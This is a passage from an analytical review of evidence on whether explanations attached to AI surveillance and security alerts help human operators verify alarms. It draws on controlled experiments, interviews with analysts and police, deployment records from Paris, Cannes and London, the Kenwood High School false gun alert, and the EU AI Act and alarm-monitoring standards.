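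The figures also match those in an earlier experiment on loan applications, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025). For the three corresponding groups, all five H values, all 15 standard deviations and 13 of the 15 averages are identical. The other two averages are the accuracies of 0.74 and 0.71, which were 0.65 and 0.63 in the loan experiment. That experiment had 306 participants in five groups, and the approximation above gives an H of about 38 for its self-reliance results. Nguyen neither cites that experiment nor explains the match. Until someone explains it, the drone-network results should not count as separate evidence that conversations cause overreliance.

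### What happened with the loan applications

The evidence has to come from the loan experiment instead. For each of ten applicants, participants read 11 facts, such as income and loan size, and decided whether the applicant was creditworthy. They could then change their answers after receiving advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

The dashboard offered five types of explanation, including charts of which facts mattered most. In the guided conversation, people chose questions from a menu and received the same types of explanation with short messages. In the free conversation, they typed their own questions, and a language model turned the explanations into prose. A fifth group used a version of the guided conversation that referred back to their own reasons, and its results were similar.

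| | No explanation | Dashboard | Guided conversation | Free conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Appropriate AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Appropriate self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Correct advice accepted | 76% | 86% | 90% | 87% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 70% | 85% | 87% | 93% |
| Average session | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 52 minutes | 62 minutes |

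The percentages of accepted advice are approximate because they are calculated from average accuracy and agreement. They include cases where the person had agreed with the AI from the start.

All the explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice, both good and bad. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group was less accurate than the AI alone. Appropriate self-reliance fell significantly with every kind of explanation, and was significantly lower with the free conversation than with the dashboard.

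Graphics therefore did not prevent overreliance. The chart-based dashboard halved appropriate self-reliance, and the guided conversation, which added text, did not lower it significantly further. The free conversation was worse than the dashboard, but it differed in several ways. People could ask anything, the language model chose which explanations to use, and its prose may have sounded more convincing than a chart with a caption.

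People who used the free conversation were also worse than those in the other explanation groups at identifying the facts that had most influenced the AI. He and colleagues suggest that explanations can create an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand a system better than they do. People who rated the explanations as more useful, or said they understood and trusted the system more, tended to overrely on it more.

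Text from a language model can improve understanding. In *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection* (2023), people scored 39.5% higher on a quiz about the system's decisions when a language model wrote the explanations than when fixed rules produced them. But such a quiz does not test whether people can recognise a wrong alert, and *eX-NIDS* (2025) criticises the experiment for not rigorously checking whether the explanations were correct. A fluent explanation could help people fully understand a mistaken decision and still lead them to accept it.

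Judging loan applications is very different from verifying alarms at a depot fence. Participants had no independent way to find out whether an applicant would repay, while an operator can often check an alarm by looking at the clip, so overreliance might be weaker with footage. The session lengths are a more direct reason for caution. They include instructions and questionnaires, and participants with explanations had to open at least two per application, but a format that nearly triples the length of a session is a poor candidate for an operator who has 45 seconds per alarm.

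### Professional analysts and written verdicts

The largest of these tests with professionals gives the best evidence on what written explanations do, though it included no graphical ones. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 security analysts checked emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing (fraud by deceptive email). Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the AI agent he tested.

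Each analyst judged 25 emails from screenshots, attachments and other files. Fifty-six could see the agent's verdict and open a short written justification. A control group of 52 saw neither. In each queue, Bono planted one wrong "malicious" verdict on a harmless email and one wrong "safe" verdict on a malicious email. The justification for the wrong "safe" verdict was taken from a similar harmless email, so it was a plausible mistake, unlike the unrelated explanations in the kitchen experiment.

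The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent, whether or not they could see it.

| Agent's verdict | Verdict and reason shown | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Safe", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Safe", wrong | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences for "safe" verdicts were significant. The group averages imply that analysts' sensitivity (d′) on these emails barely changed, at about 1.3 without the agent's help and 1.2 with it. Their criterion rose from about −0.3 to 0.5, meaning they needed much more evidence to call an email malicious, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed far more attacks.

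The written reasons may not have caused this shift. Analysts who saw the verdicts were also told that 95% of "safe" verdicts were correct, and they received the emails in a different order from the control group. Each analyst saw only one wrong verdict of each kind, so the figures for mistakes come from about 50 decisions per group.

For "malicious" verdicts, the closest equivalent to an alarm, analysts with the agent's help were not significantly more likely to accept a mistake. They spent more time on malicious emails than the control group did, which Bono takes as a sign that they were not simply approving the agent's verdicts. But d′ for these emails was almost the same in both groups (about 1.1 with help and 1.0 without), so there is no sign that the reasons helped analysts separate real threats from false ones.

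A "safe" verdict is more like a message to an operator that an alarm is probably false. The home-care tool from Murcia produces such messages, and a video system might display "Probable false alarm: vegetation moving in the wind." Bono's results suggest that operators should be more cautious about these messages than about the alarms.

Bono's professionals, the loan participants and Rajhans' novices all accepted some wrong advice too readily when it came with a written explanation. The most worrying text came from a language model that could answer any question fluently. The loan experiment provides the clearest evidence that explanations caused the overreliance, because its control group received the same advice without them. Its participants also relied too much on advice explained with charts, so the evidence does not show that text is always more dangerous.

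Nguyen proposes making people check the evidence before they can agree with the AI. For example, when the AI's confidence is low, an analyst might have to match its claim to a trend in a chart before confirming an alert. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which similar steps reduced overreliance. At the depot, an operator might have to click on the tool in the clip before confirming "man with a cutting tool". This would take a few seconds per alarm, and the operator might notice that the tool was a torch. An equivalent step for dismissals would have to make the operator look at the part of the scene the system had called harmless.

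## What people who check alarms say: interviews and surveys

Interviews and surveys can show what operators need to know about an alert, whether they would accept a new tool, and why they stopped using an old one. They can also uncover problems that an experiment may miss. For example, a step that makes operators click on the evidence might reduce mistakes in an experiment but fail in a control room, because operators may find a way round it on a busy night.

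Interviews and surveys cannot show whether people judge alerts correctly, because an operator who dismisses a real alarm often never finds out. If an intruder at the depot leaves without taking anything, the operator who dismissed the alert will remember it as another false alarm, and may remember the explanation that helped to dismiss it as useful. Opinions can also be a poor guide to decisions. In the loan experiment, people who said they trusted the AI more tended to rely on it too much.

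### A tool for police officers

Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) worked with six police agencies in Virginia on a tool for reviewing video from several patrol robots at once (*Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*). They first asked five officers which events the tool should report. The officers dropped "climbing fence" from the list because at most one of them considered it relevant to public safety, and they gave loitering the lowest of four priorities. An operator guarding the depot would probably rank both much higher.

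The officers also said that the same act can be innocent or criminal depending on the place and time. A parked vehicle might be there for a delivery or a crime. Two of the five therefore wanted the system to explain why it flagged behaviour as abnormal. One said, "I need to know why it thinks this is evidence." All five preferred a little accurate help to more automation, which might just give them more to check.

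To record test footage, the researchers drove a robot along ten routes on a university campus, once by day and once by night, while 22 student actors staged 156 events. The tool treats each route as a separate robot and produces its alerts in four steps.

1. A detector draws boxes around people, vehicles and other objects, and a tracker follows them.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, receives the marked video in overlapping clips of about ten seconds. Its instructions tell it to act as a surveillance analyst and list the events to look for.
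3. For each clip, the model returns a type of event, a description, a reason, and a confidence level of high, medium or low.
4. The software adds a still picture, choosing the frame that contains the most objects.

The officer sees the result as a card. Clicking the picture starts the video at the beginning of the event and moves a map and a timeline to the same moment. For the electrician at the depot, an invented card might read:

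> Carrying suspicious object. A man is standing at the fence with a tool in his hand. He is alone at night beside a restricted area. Confidence: high.

The way the software chooses the picture could cause mistakes. If a van drove past during the clip, the software would probably choose a picture with the van in view, even if the electrician's hands were hidden then. The confidence level is the model's own rating of its answer, and Zhou and colleagues do not report whether "high" alerts were right more often than "low" ones.

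### More events found, and more false alarms

Zhou and colleagues compared their tool with Gemini 2.0 on its own. They split the footage into 30-second segments and measured precision, recall (the share of abnormal segments found) and F1, the harmonic mean of the two.

| | Day | Night | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, new tool | 53% | 79% | 66% |
| Recall, Gemini 2.0 | 35% | 37% | 36% |
| Precision, new tool | 51% | 44% | 47% |
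| Precision, Gemini 2.0 | 77% | 62% | 70% |
| F1, new tool | 0.497 | 0.540 | 0.519 |
| F1, Gemini 2.0 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.453 |

The new tool's F1 score was 6% higher by day, 23% higher by night and 15% higher overall. These are relative gains, and the overall score rose by less than seven points on a 100-point scale.

The tool found more events than Gemini but also raised many more false alarms. Based on the published rates, it flagged about 245 of the 379 abnormal segments and 275 of the 804 normal ones, while Gemini flagged about 135 and 60. Zhou and colleagues chose this trade-off because they consider a missed incident worse than an unnecessary check.

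The footage lasted 470 minutes, so the tool raised about 35 false alarms per hour of video. Ten robots patrolling at once would produce a false alarm about every ten seconds, unless the software merged neighbouring segments. Precision would also be far lower on a real patrol. Actors staged abnormal events in 32% of the test segments, but if only 1% of segments were abnormal, about one alert in 50 would be real.

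### What nine officers said about it

Nine officers from five of the agencies then tried the tool in sessions of 75 to 120 minutes that included an interview. Five were detectives, and three listed real-time crime work among their duties. In one task, which was close to alarm verification, they reviewed the alerts from one shift and separated significant events from false alarms. Zhou and colleagues knew which events the actors had staged, so they could have scored these decisions, but they report only what the officers said.

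Six of the nine officers welcomed the written reasons, even imperfect ones, as a way to assess the system's reasoning. Six also said that the cards let them dismiss many false alarms "at a glance", though the officer quoted had recognised the mistake from the picture. Another said that even a wrong alert saved time, because it took them straight to the right part of the footage. The officers may have valued the text mainly as part of a card that took them to the video. This fits the prediction that text helps more when one click opens the right moment of the clip, but nobody tried the cards without the text.

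The officers used the confidence levels to decide how carefully to check each alert. One detective would double-check everything about a low-confidence alert, but for a high-confidence one could "rely more on the detection and just validate". This approach makes sense only if high-confidence alerts are more often correct. Two others wanted people to review possible assaults and other serious incidents even when the system's confidence was low.

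All nine felt that the tool substantially reduced their workload, but they were comparing it with watching all the footage. One officer in the first group described searching three or four hours of video for 15 seconds that mattered. An operator who already has an alert and a ten-second clip can save much less time.

Their reservations were about errors, evidence and privacy:

- Three of the nine said that the system must avoid too many wrong detections, and one wanted someone to screen its alerts before they reached frontline officers.
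- Four saw a legal risk in relying too heavily on evidence that an AI had selected.
- Four wanted safeguards against misuse, such as requiring a case number before an officer could search for a person by clothing. In the first group, four of the five had raised privacy and public acceptance as concerns.

The praise may be somewhat generous, because four of the nine were probably also in the first group, which had helped to design the tool. They match members of that group in rank, agency, duties and, to within a year, length of service.

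### What cyber analysts ask for

*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of 248 cyber analysts and interviews with 24. It reports almost no percentages from the survey, so most of its evidence comes from the interviews.

When an alert arrived, the analysts wanted a brief explanation of what had triggered it and what to do next. One said that detailed explanation of the algorithm "slows me down". They also wanted local context. One manager could make little of a confidence score of 92% without knowing which logs or past incidents had produced it. Others wanted the system to connect related alerts so they could see whether several alarms belonged to one attack. Experienced analysts had less use for step-by-step guidance but thought it could help beginners.

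One analyst called the graphics just "OK" compared with the basic facts of the incident. Most people in McRee's survey preferred graphics, but they were choosing between two versions of the same results, whereas this analyst was deciding what to look at first.

Rastogi and colleagues also present a curve on which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation, then falls as the detail becomes overwhelming. They drew it by rating interview statements for trust and amount of detail, then plotting the averages. The curve therefore summarises what analysts said about trust, not how their trust or decisions changed when they received different explanations.

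The paper also reports that the researchers' proposed design cut the average time per alert from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. It does not give the number of analysts or explain how the researchers chose the ten alerts, so this is weak evidence of a benefit.

Participants were willing to accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One reasoned that extra information with 60% accuracy would still save time in about 60% of cases. This reasoning leaves out the time lost in the other 40% and any attacks the analyst might miss because of wrong information.

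### Tables of important features

For *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten staff at one security operations centre in 2022. They showed the staff two alerts about someone scanning a network for weaknesses. The first came from a hand-written rule that fires when one address sends more than 50 packets in a second. The second came from a neural network, and was shown first without an explanation and then with tables from SHAP and LIME listing the three features that had contributed most to its score. One row gave "No next header for IPv6" an importance of 0.18.

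The staff found the rule-based alert detailed and easy to understand, which is unsurprising because most already worked with such alerts. They thought the neural network's alert required more knowledge and skill. Nobody measured how long the analysis took, but the staff did not expect either kind of alert to be faster to analyse. One participant disagreed, saying that the tables pointed to features they would never have thought of checking and so sped up the work.

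Many of the staff wanted to know more about the model than the tables showed. This surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had planned to hide such details. Unlike the analysts who ignored the workings of the algorithm, who were talking about the first moments after an alert, the Oslo staff were considering whether to trust an unfamiliar system, with no alarms waiting. A control room could meet both needs by teaching operators during training how the detector works and keeping the alert short.

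The staff also wanted to know how often a rule or model had been right, and what colleagues had concluded about earlier alerts of the same type. For a camera, the equivalent would be the notice about recent false alarms described earlier.

### Analysts explaining their own decisions

Asking people what helps them assumes that they know how they reach their decisions. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested this assumption with twelve analysts at a European security operations centre. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases based on real alarms from their own workplace. They used their normal tools and wrote a reason for each decision.

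| Result | Decisions (of 72) |
|---|---|
| Correct, with a valid reason | 22 |
| Correct, with a wrong or vague reason | 35 |
| Correct, with no reason | 3 |
| Wrong or missing | 12 |

The analysts were right 83% of the time, but gave a valid reason for only 37% of their correct decisions. In one case, a firewall rule for software developers had triggered the alarm. Eleven analysts recognised it as false, but only one of them could explain why. For a real attack, some just repeated the name of the alert, "Suspected Botnet", as their reason.

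Four of the six cases were false alarms, so someone who dismissed every alarm would have been right 67% of the time. The analysts did better than that. Their pooled answers give a d′ of about 2.2, which means they could tell real alarms from false ones, even when they couldn't explain how. The researchers scored one case as a false alarm, but a footnote describes it as a true one. If the footnote is right, the analysts' accuracy falls to 75%.

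Some of the reasons may have been weak because the analysts had only about five minutes per case, including the writing. Moosmann and colleagues also judged the reasons strictly. They did not accept that security software had recognised a tool as malicious as a reason, because that would apply to any of the software's alarms.

Even so, the results suggest that interviews can be misleading. Analysts with more experience or confidence did not necessarily give better reasons. Many said afterwards that information had been missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or in a database of the company's equipment. In an interview, they might have asked for more data, even though their problem was finding the right entry in time.

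This gap is probably smaller with video. An operator who dismisses an alarm because the clip shows a fox can easily say so. But when a clip is blurred, operators may also rely on a feeling that something looks normal. If they then have to write a report, they may copy the system's explanation, as some of the analysts copied the name of the alert.

### Which wishes suit physical security

Some of these wishes should apply to almost any alarm, while others depend on the kind of data that analysts check.

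| Wish | Who expressed it | Likely value at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the right moment in the footage | Police officers | High |
| A short reason for the alert | Police officers and cyber analysts | High, if the operator can check it |
| Local context | Police officers and cyber analysts | High |
| The past accuracy of the rule or model | Cyber analysts | High |
| Related alerts joined into one account | Cyber analysts | High if an event spans several cameras |
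| Recommended next steps | Cyber analysts | Low for verification |
| Links to known malware, hostile addresses or software weaknesses | Cyber analysts | None for camera alarms |

Local context could be the most useful addition in the electrician example. A note such as "An electrician is due to work at the north fence until 03:00" would give the operator information that the clip doesn't show. It could also lead the operator to dismiss an intruder dressed as an electrician, so the operator would still need to confirm by radio who was there.

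Recommended steps suit cyber analysts, who may have to choose between isolating a computer, blocking an address and passing the case to a colleague. The depot's operator mainly decides whether to send a guard, so a recommendation to send one assumes that the alarm is real. It would probably make the operator more willing to accept alarms (a lower criterion) without improving their ability to tell real alarms from false ones (d′).

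Cyber analysts also asked for brevity, but they often have minutes for each alert. An explanation they consider short could still be too long for an operator who has 45 seconds.

### Two figures without a traceable study

*AI security camera* (2026) is a web page from the company that sells VP Agent Suite, a surveillance software product. It claims that more than 70% of surveillance operators in one study were uncomfortable with AI alerts that lacked a clear reason, and that explanations can increase operators' trust by up to 40%.

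For the 70% figure, the page cites "Artificial Intelligence in Law Enforcement Surveillance", which matches the main title of a doctoral thesis by Ezzeddine (2024). The thesis is about how citizens react to and resist police use of AI, which the page's citation leaves out. The abstract describes interviews, online experiments and walks on which people discussed surveillance, and does not mention surveillance operators. If the company meant this thesis, it is the wrong kind of study to support the claim.

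The 40% figure is even less well supported. The page credits it to a work whose title is cut off after "Human-centered perspectives on trust, usability, and ethical". Searches for that title did not find the work, so it is unclear who took part, what kind of explanation they saw and how their trust was measured. The page also links the work to a quotation from a "Dr Jane Smith", without giving her affiliation.

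Even in a sound study, "up to 40%" would describe the largest effect, not the typical one. A rise from 2.5 to 3.5 on a five-point scale is a 40% increase. The operators could also have become more trusting of false alarms as well as real ones.

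## Evidence from systems in use

Records from systems in use cover what the experiments mostly lacked, which is people handling live alerts as part of their job. They are harder to interpret, because organisations tend to count alerts and interventions, not wrong decisions. When an alert ends badly, the failure may lie in any of four places:

- Detection: the software reports something that isn't there, or misses something that is.
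- Explanation: the operator gets a misleading reason for the alert, or none.
- Verification: the operator misjudges the alert.
- Communication: a correct decision does not reach the people who act.

### Alerts without reasons at the Paris Games

A French law of May 2023 temporarily allowed software to analyse live security video at large events, including the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), covers about 30 events and 800 cameras. The participants were the Paris police, the national railway (SNCF), the Paris metro operator (RATP) and the town of Cannes.

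None of their operators received an explanation. An alert gave the type of event, the camera and the time, but did not mark the cause on the picture. The software could display the cause while technicians were setting it up, but not in live use. At SNCF, it outlined people and objects during analysis, then deleted the outlines immediately. The operator had to search the picture, and often those from neighbouring cameras, to find what had caused the alert.

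The evaluation therefore cannot show whether explanations work, but it gives a good idea of the alerts they would have to explain.

| Organisation and type of alert | Alerts | False | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics: person in a forbidden area | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics: abandoned object | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |
| RATP, Olympics: crowd density | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
| SNCF, Olympics: abandoned object | 270 | 168 (62%) | 21 |
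| Paris police, Paralympics: all types | 431 | 45 (10%) | 55 |

Each organisation defined a relevant alert differently, so the figures in the last column are not comparable. At RATP, a relevant alert was one that the operators passed to the security control room. They passed on 14 of 2,085 alerts, or about one in 150, although 1,569 were technically correct.

Most of the irrelevant alerts were therefore correct detections. The Comité d'évaluation separates technical false alarms, in which the software is wrong, from operational ones, such as a correct report of a maintenance worker on the track. Of the 102 objects that SNCF's system correctly reported as unattended during the Olympics, 81 were cleaning equipment. Many security staff were also in the stations for the Games, which often made a further response unnecessary.

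A box around the detected object might have helped operators dismiss the technical false alarms faster. Of SNCF's 168 false reports of abandoned objects, 94 were triggered by station furniture and 35 by puddles, reflections or other effects of the surroundings. In a busy station, an operator who knows only that there is an "abandoned object" somewhere in the picture may take a while to find what triggered the alarm. Perspective caused another common error. The head and chest of someone standing on a platform could overlap the track in the picture, and the software then reported a person on the track. A box around the person and a line around the forbidden area would have made this error obvious.

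A box would have helped less when the software found a real suitcase but the owner was standing just outside the picture, because the operator needs a view from a second camera to dismiss that alert.

RATP would have liked the software to mark the picture, but SNCF preferred its operators to analyse the picture without influence from the software. The chocolate experiment gives some support to both positions, because correct boxes prevented many errors and misplaced ones caused many. One SNCF operator said that false alerts did not bother him because he always understood why they had occurred. However, the Comité d'évaluation notes that operators did not always find the cause easily.

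Police operators wanted alerts to make a sound so that they would not have to watch the screen constantly, and they disliked working with three separate interfaces. One officer called the technology "perhaps the future, not the present". Opinions at SNCF were more favourable, and five of six operators in an internal survey wanted the trials to continue.

The alerts came with no explanation, but they sometimes led to useful action. At the Gare du Nord in Paris, an alert led an SNCF operator to notice someone on the Eurostar tracks. The operator called station security, and the police stopped the person further along. But SNCF counted only three interventions from its 989 alerts during the Olympics.

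### Mistakes that nobody counted

The French figures are weak evidence of how well operators verified alerts. Each organisation decided for itself which alerts were true, and the Comité d'évaluation reports no independent review of those that operators dismissed. If an operator overlooked an intruder and recorded a false alarm, the mistake would appear in the table as a software error. RATP reduced this risk by having two people check every doubtful alert.

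The organisations rarely measured what the software missed either, because someone would have had to watch all the video. The committee asked several times for checks on a sample, but only some organisations did them. In one case, the software had reported two police patrols in a forbidden area beside the rowing venue at Vaires-sur-Marne. At the committee's request, the police confirmed that no other patrols had been there that day. The software had therefore missed none, which is encouraging, but the test covered only two events.

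The word "intervention" is unreliable. RATP claims 62 operational interventions based directly on alerts, but according to the Comité d'évaluation, operators sent 62 cases to the control room for further checks, and only a few led to an intervention.

A report by the French Sénat concludes that the experiment did not allow a real evaluation of whether such software is worth using. The 2030 Winter Games may offer another opportunity, since an Assemblée nationale document on the Games discusses running the experiment there. The organisers could outline the cause of the alert in a random half of cases and have a second team judge all the alerts afterwards. The software already calculates the outlines, so the main extra cost would be the second team.

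### Two alarms a minute in Cannes

At the Cannes Film Festival in May 2024, 17 cameras raised 37,194 alarms in 13 days, or about two a minute. One municipal police officer at a time dealt with them, day and night. The officers handled 25,639 of the alarms, none of which required anyone to go and look.

That is about 1,970 alarms a day, slightly more than the 1,920 that one post could clear at most in Bandlow and colleagues' model. It leaves an average of 44 seconds per alarm, with no breaks. The officers probably closed many alarms after a glance, though the Comité d'évaluation does not report how long they took.

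The officers did not have time to check the other 11,555 alarms (31%). They would have missed any real emergency among them, and explanations would not have helped because nobody had time to read them. This was mainly a detection failure, which made proper verification impossible.

For later events, the town chose better-placed cameras and the supplier raised the thresholds. False alarms fell, and officers who had found the first version discouraging became more positive. The software still confused weapons with pushchairs and bag straps. One alert sent officers to a Christmas market, where they found a blunt sword someone had won as a prize. The alert was reasonable, but the officers needed to see the sword up close to know it was harmless.

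The town improved verification without adding any explanation, but it did not measure how many real events, if any, the higher thresholds hid.

### Pictures for station supervisors in London

Transport for London (TfL) gave its staff pictures with alerts. From October 2022 to September 2023, it tested software at Willesden Green, a small Underground station with 20-year-old cameras. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* describes the results of this trial, or "proof of concept".

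Supervisors received alerts on a computer or tablet with one or more stills, in which the software had blurred people's faces. For some types of event, they could click through three stills taken a second apart. In TfL's example of someone falling on the stairs, a green box around the person turns red when they reach the floor, and the system then sends the alert. This suggests that supervisors saw marked pictures, although the review does not describe this directly. It also describes no written reasons or confidence figures.

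Three stills could show someone jumping over a ticket gate, but they could not confirm that a person had sat on a bench for more than ten minutes, which also triggered an alert. The supervisor had to believe the software, watch the live camera or walk to the platform. Because the bench alert concerned possible suicide risk, a short chart of how long the person had been there, or a link to the earlier video, might have been more useful than extra stills.

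Supervisors had three ways to answer an alert:

- "Valid (Action Required)" meant that the software was right and the supervisor needed to act.
- "Valid (No Action Required)" meant that it was right but the event was harmless, such as a member of staff in a forbidden area.
- "Invalid" meant that it was wrong.

This system is better than a choice between true and false because it separates the two kinds of false alarm. The main text of the review gives no totals for the three answers, and some of the totals would be misleading. The software correctly detected children following their parents through the ticket gates, but TfL marked these alerts "Invalid" to train the software to ignore them. Anyone calculating accuracy from the labels would count these correct detections as errors.

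The system generated more than 44,000 alerts. It closed 25,000 automatically and sent more than 19,000 to supervisors, an average of 55 a day. Staff acknowledged over 60%, presumably of the alerts sent to them, but the share varied by type of alert. Some alerts came from simulations that TfL staged to train and test the software.

| Type of alert | Alerts | Acknowledged by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarding, including people beyond the yellow line or on a bench for a long time | Over 4,500 | 36% |
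| Crime and anti-social behaviour | 720 | 63% |

Supervisors therefore did not acknowledge about 2,900 safeguarding alerts. They may have acted on some of these without pressing a button, and TfL reports a huge increase in announcements telling passengers to step back from the yellow line. An acknowledgement also does not prove that a supervisor checked the alert promptly. Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days later, and TfL eventually set the system to close alerts more than an hour old.

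Supervisors did not have to use the system and had other work to do, and their use of it declined towards the end of the trial. They also objected to some accurate alerts. The software recognised litter well, but staff did not want a message about every newspaper, so TfL switched that alert off. TfL also switched off the alert for a platform gate where the software kept reporting train drivers who were supposed to be there. A better explanation would not have made either alert worth reading.

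The largest group of alerts, more than 26,000, concerned people who had not paid. TfL had planned for its ticket inspectors to check these, but there were sometimes over 300 a day and it considered the software highly accurate, so it had the system acknowledge them automatically, with no human check. The lack of a check matters less for statistics about unpaid fares than for an alert that could send armed police to a teenager.

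### A cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, an AI system reported a possible gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. It had flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who was holding a bag of chips. The system, Omnilert, searches video from school cameras for firearms and sends alerts to staff. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline.

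| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

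The reviewers made the right decision within two minutes, but police still arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation. *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, by the local television station WMAR, quotes Allen recalling about eight police cars and officers pointing guns at him. The police searched him and found no weapon. According to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, body-camera footage shows officers doubting the alert, but they had already detained him.

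The state's Inspector General for Education investigated how this happened, and the Baltimore Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Under the official procedure, only the safety staff were supposed to judge it. Others, such as the principal, received alerts and cancellations only to keep them informed.

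The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation, which arrived as another text. The principal said they noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

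In some ways, the principal did what a good explanation should encourage by returning to the video and looking closely. But focusing on the video made it easier to miss the judgement of the people who had already checked it. A safer design would replace the alert with the cancellation on every phone, including in the video window.

Each of the four possible failures looks different in this case:

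- The detection was false.
- Neither Baltimore County Public Schools nor The Baltimore Banner describes a written reason, a box or a confidence figure in the alert, so nobody can tell from these records whether an explanation misled the principal.
- The official verification was correct, although the principal seems to have judged the same video differently.
- Communication failed, first when the principal missed the cancellation, and again when the call reached officers who did not know about it. One of the three people who had cancelled the alert worked with the police department, so the department had the right information but did not get it to the officers it sent.

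The cause of the detection was still unclear after the event. A company spokesperson said the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image had made it look like a gun. The inspector general said the software had reacted to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, not to the bag itself. Both accounts are plausible. Engineers could test them by altering the light on the bag or the position of the hand in the recorded frames and running the detector again.

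Allen is Black, and his family suspects racial bias. The inspector general found that the software had shown none, because it considers moving objects and not race. But a detector that ignores race can still raise more false alarms for some groups, so comparing its error rates across groups would be a better test. Allen's grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have reported white students. That concerns how people verified the alert, which the finding about the software does not cover.

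Reviewers had checked thousands of earlier alerts in the school system since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to law enforcement. This supports having trained people check alerts, but the published figure does not show how many of the calls concerned real guns, or whether reviewers ever dismissed an alert about a real gun.

The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, holding training twice a year, and using the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The school system accepted the recommendations. They mostly address communication, where the clearest failure occurred.

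A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School in the same county. Staff moved students elsewhere while officers searched the school and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Verification failed as well as detection if a reviewer confirmed the alert, but if a reviewer cancelled it, communication failed again. To determine which happened, an investigator would need the record of who made the decision and the image they saw.

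### What laws and standards require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

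These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain police systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A camera that only reports a person at the depot's fence is probably not on the list, but one that identifies the person by their face might be.

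Article 14 does not require a text, chart, replay or box for each alert. A manufacturer might meet part of the duty with an explanation, but the law is not evidence that explanations would help operators make better decisions. Kenwood also shows the limits of a rule about overseeing the software, because the reviewers could overrule the system and did so almost at once, but the police still came.

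The Monitoring Association, a US trade body for alarm-monitoring companies, publishes standards approved by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). One, ANSI/TMA CS-V-01, sets out procedures for checking an alarm before calling the police, such as phoning at least two numbers connected with the site. Another, ANSI/TMA-AVS-01, gives each alarm a level.

| Level | What the monitoring centre has established |
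|---|---|
| 0 | No need to call the police |
| 1 | A call is needed, but there is little or no further information |
| 2 | A person is present, or very probably present, with unknown intentions |
| 3 | A person is present and is threatening property |
| 4 | A person is present and is threatening someone's life |

The levels encourage operators to separate what they can see from what they suspect. If the operator saw the electrician at the depot only as a man by the fence and did not know why he was there, the call would be level 2. If the operator believed a caption saying the man had a cutting tool and was trying to break in, the call could become level 3, and police might treat it as more urgent. A persuasive but wrong explanation could therefore affect the response even when the operator was right that a person was present.

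The standard gives police and monitoring companies a common scale, but a score can still be based on wrong information. To find out whether explanations improve scoring, companies could compare the levels operators assign with what officers find when they arrive, both when operators have explanations and when they don't. They would also need to review a sample of level 0 alarms, because no officer goes to those.
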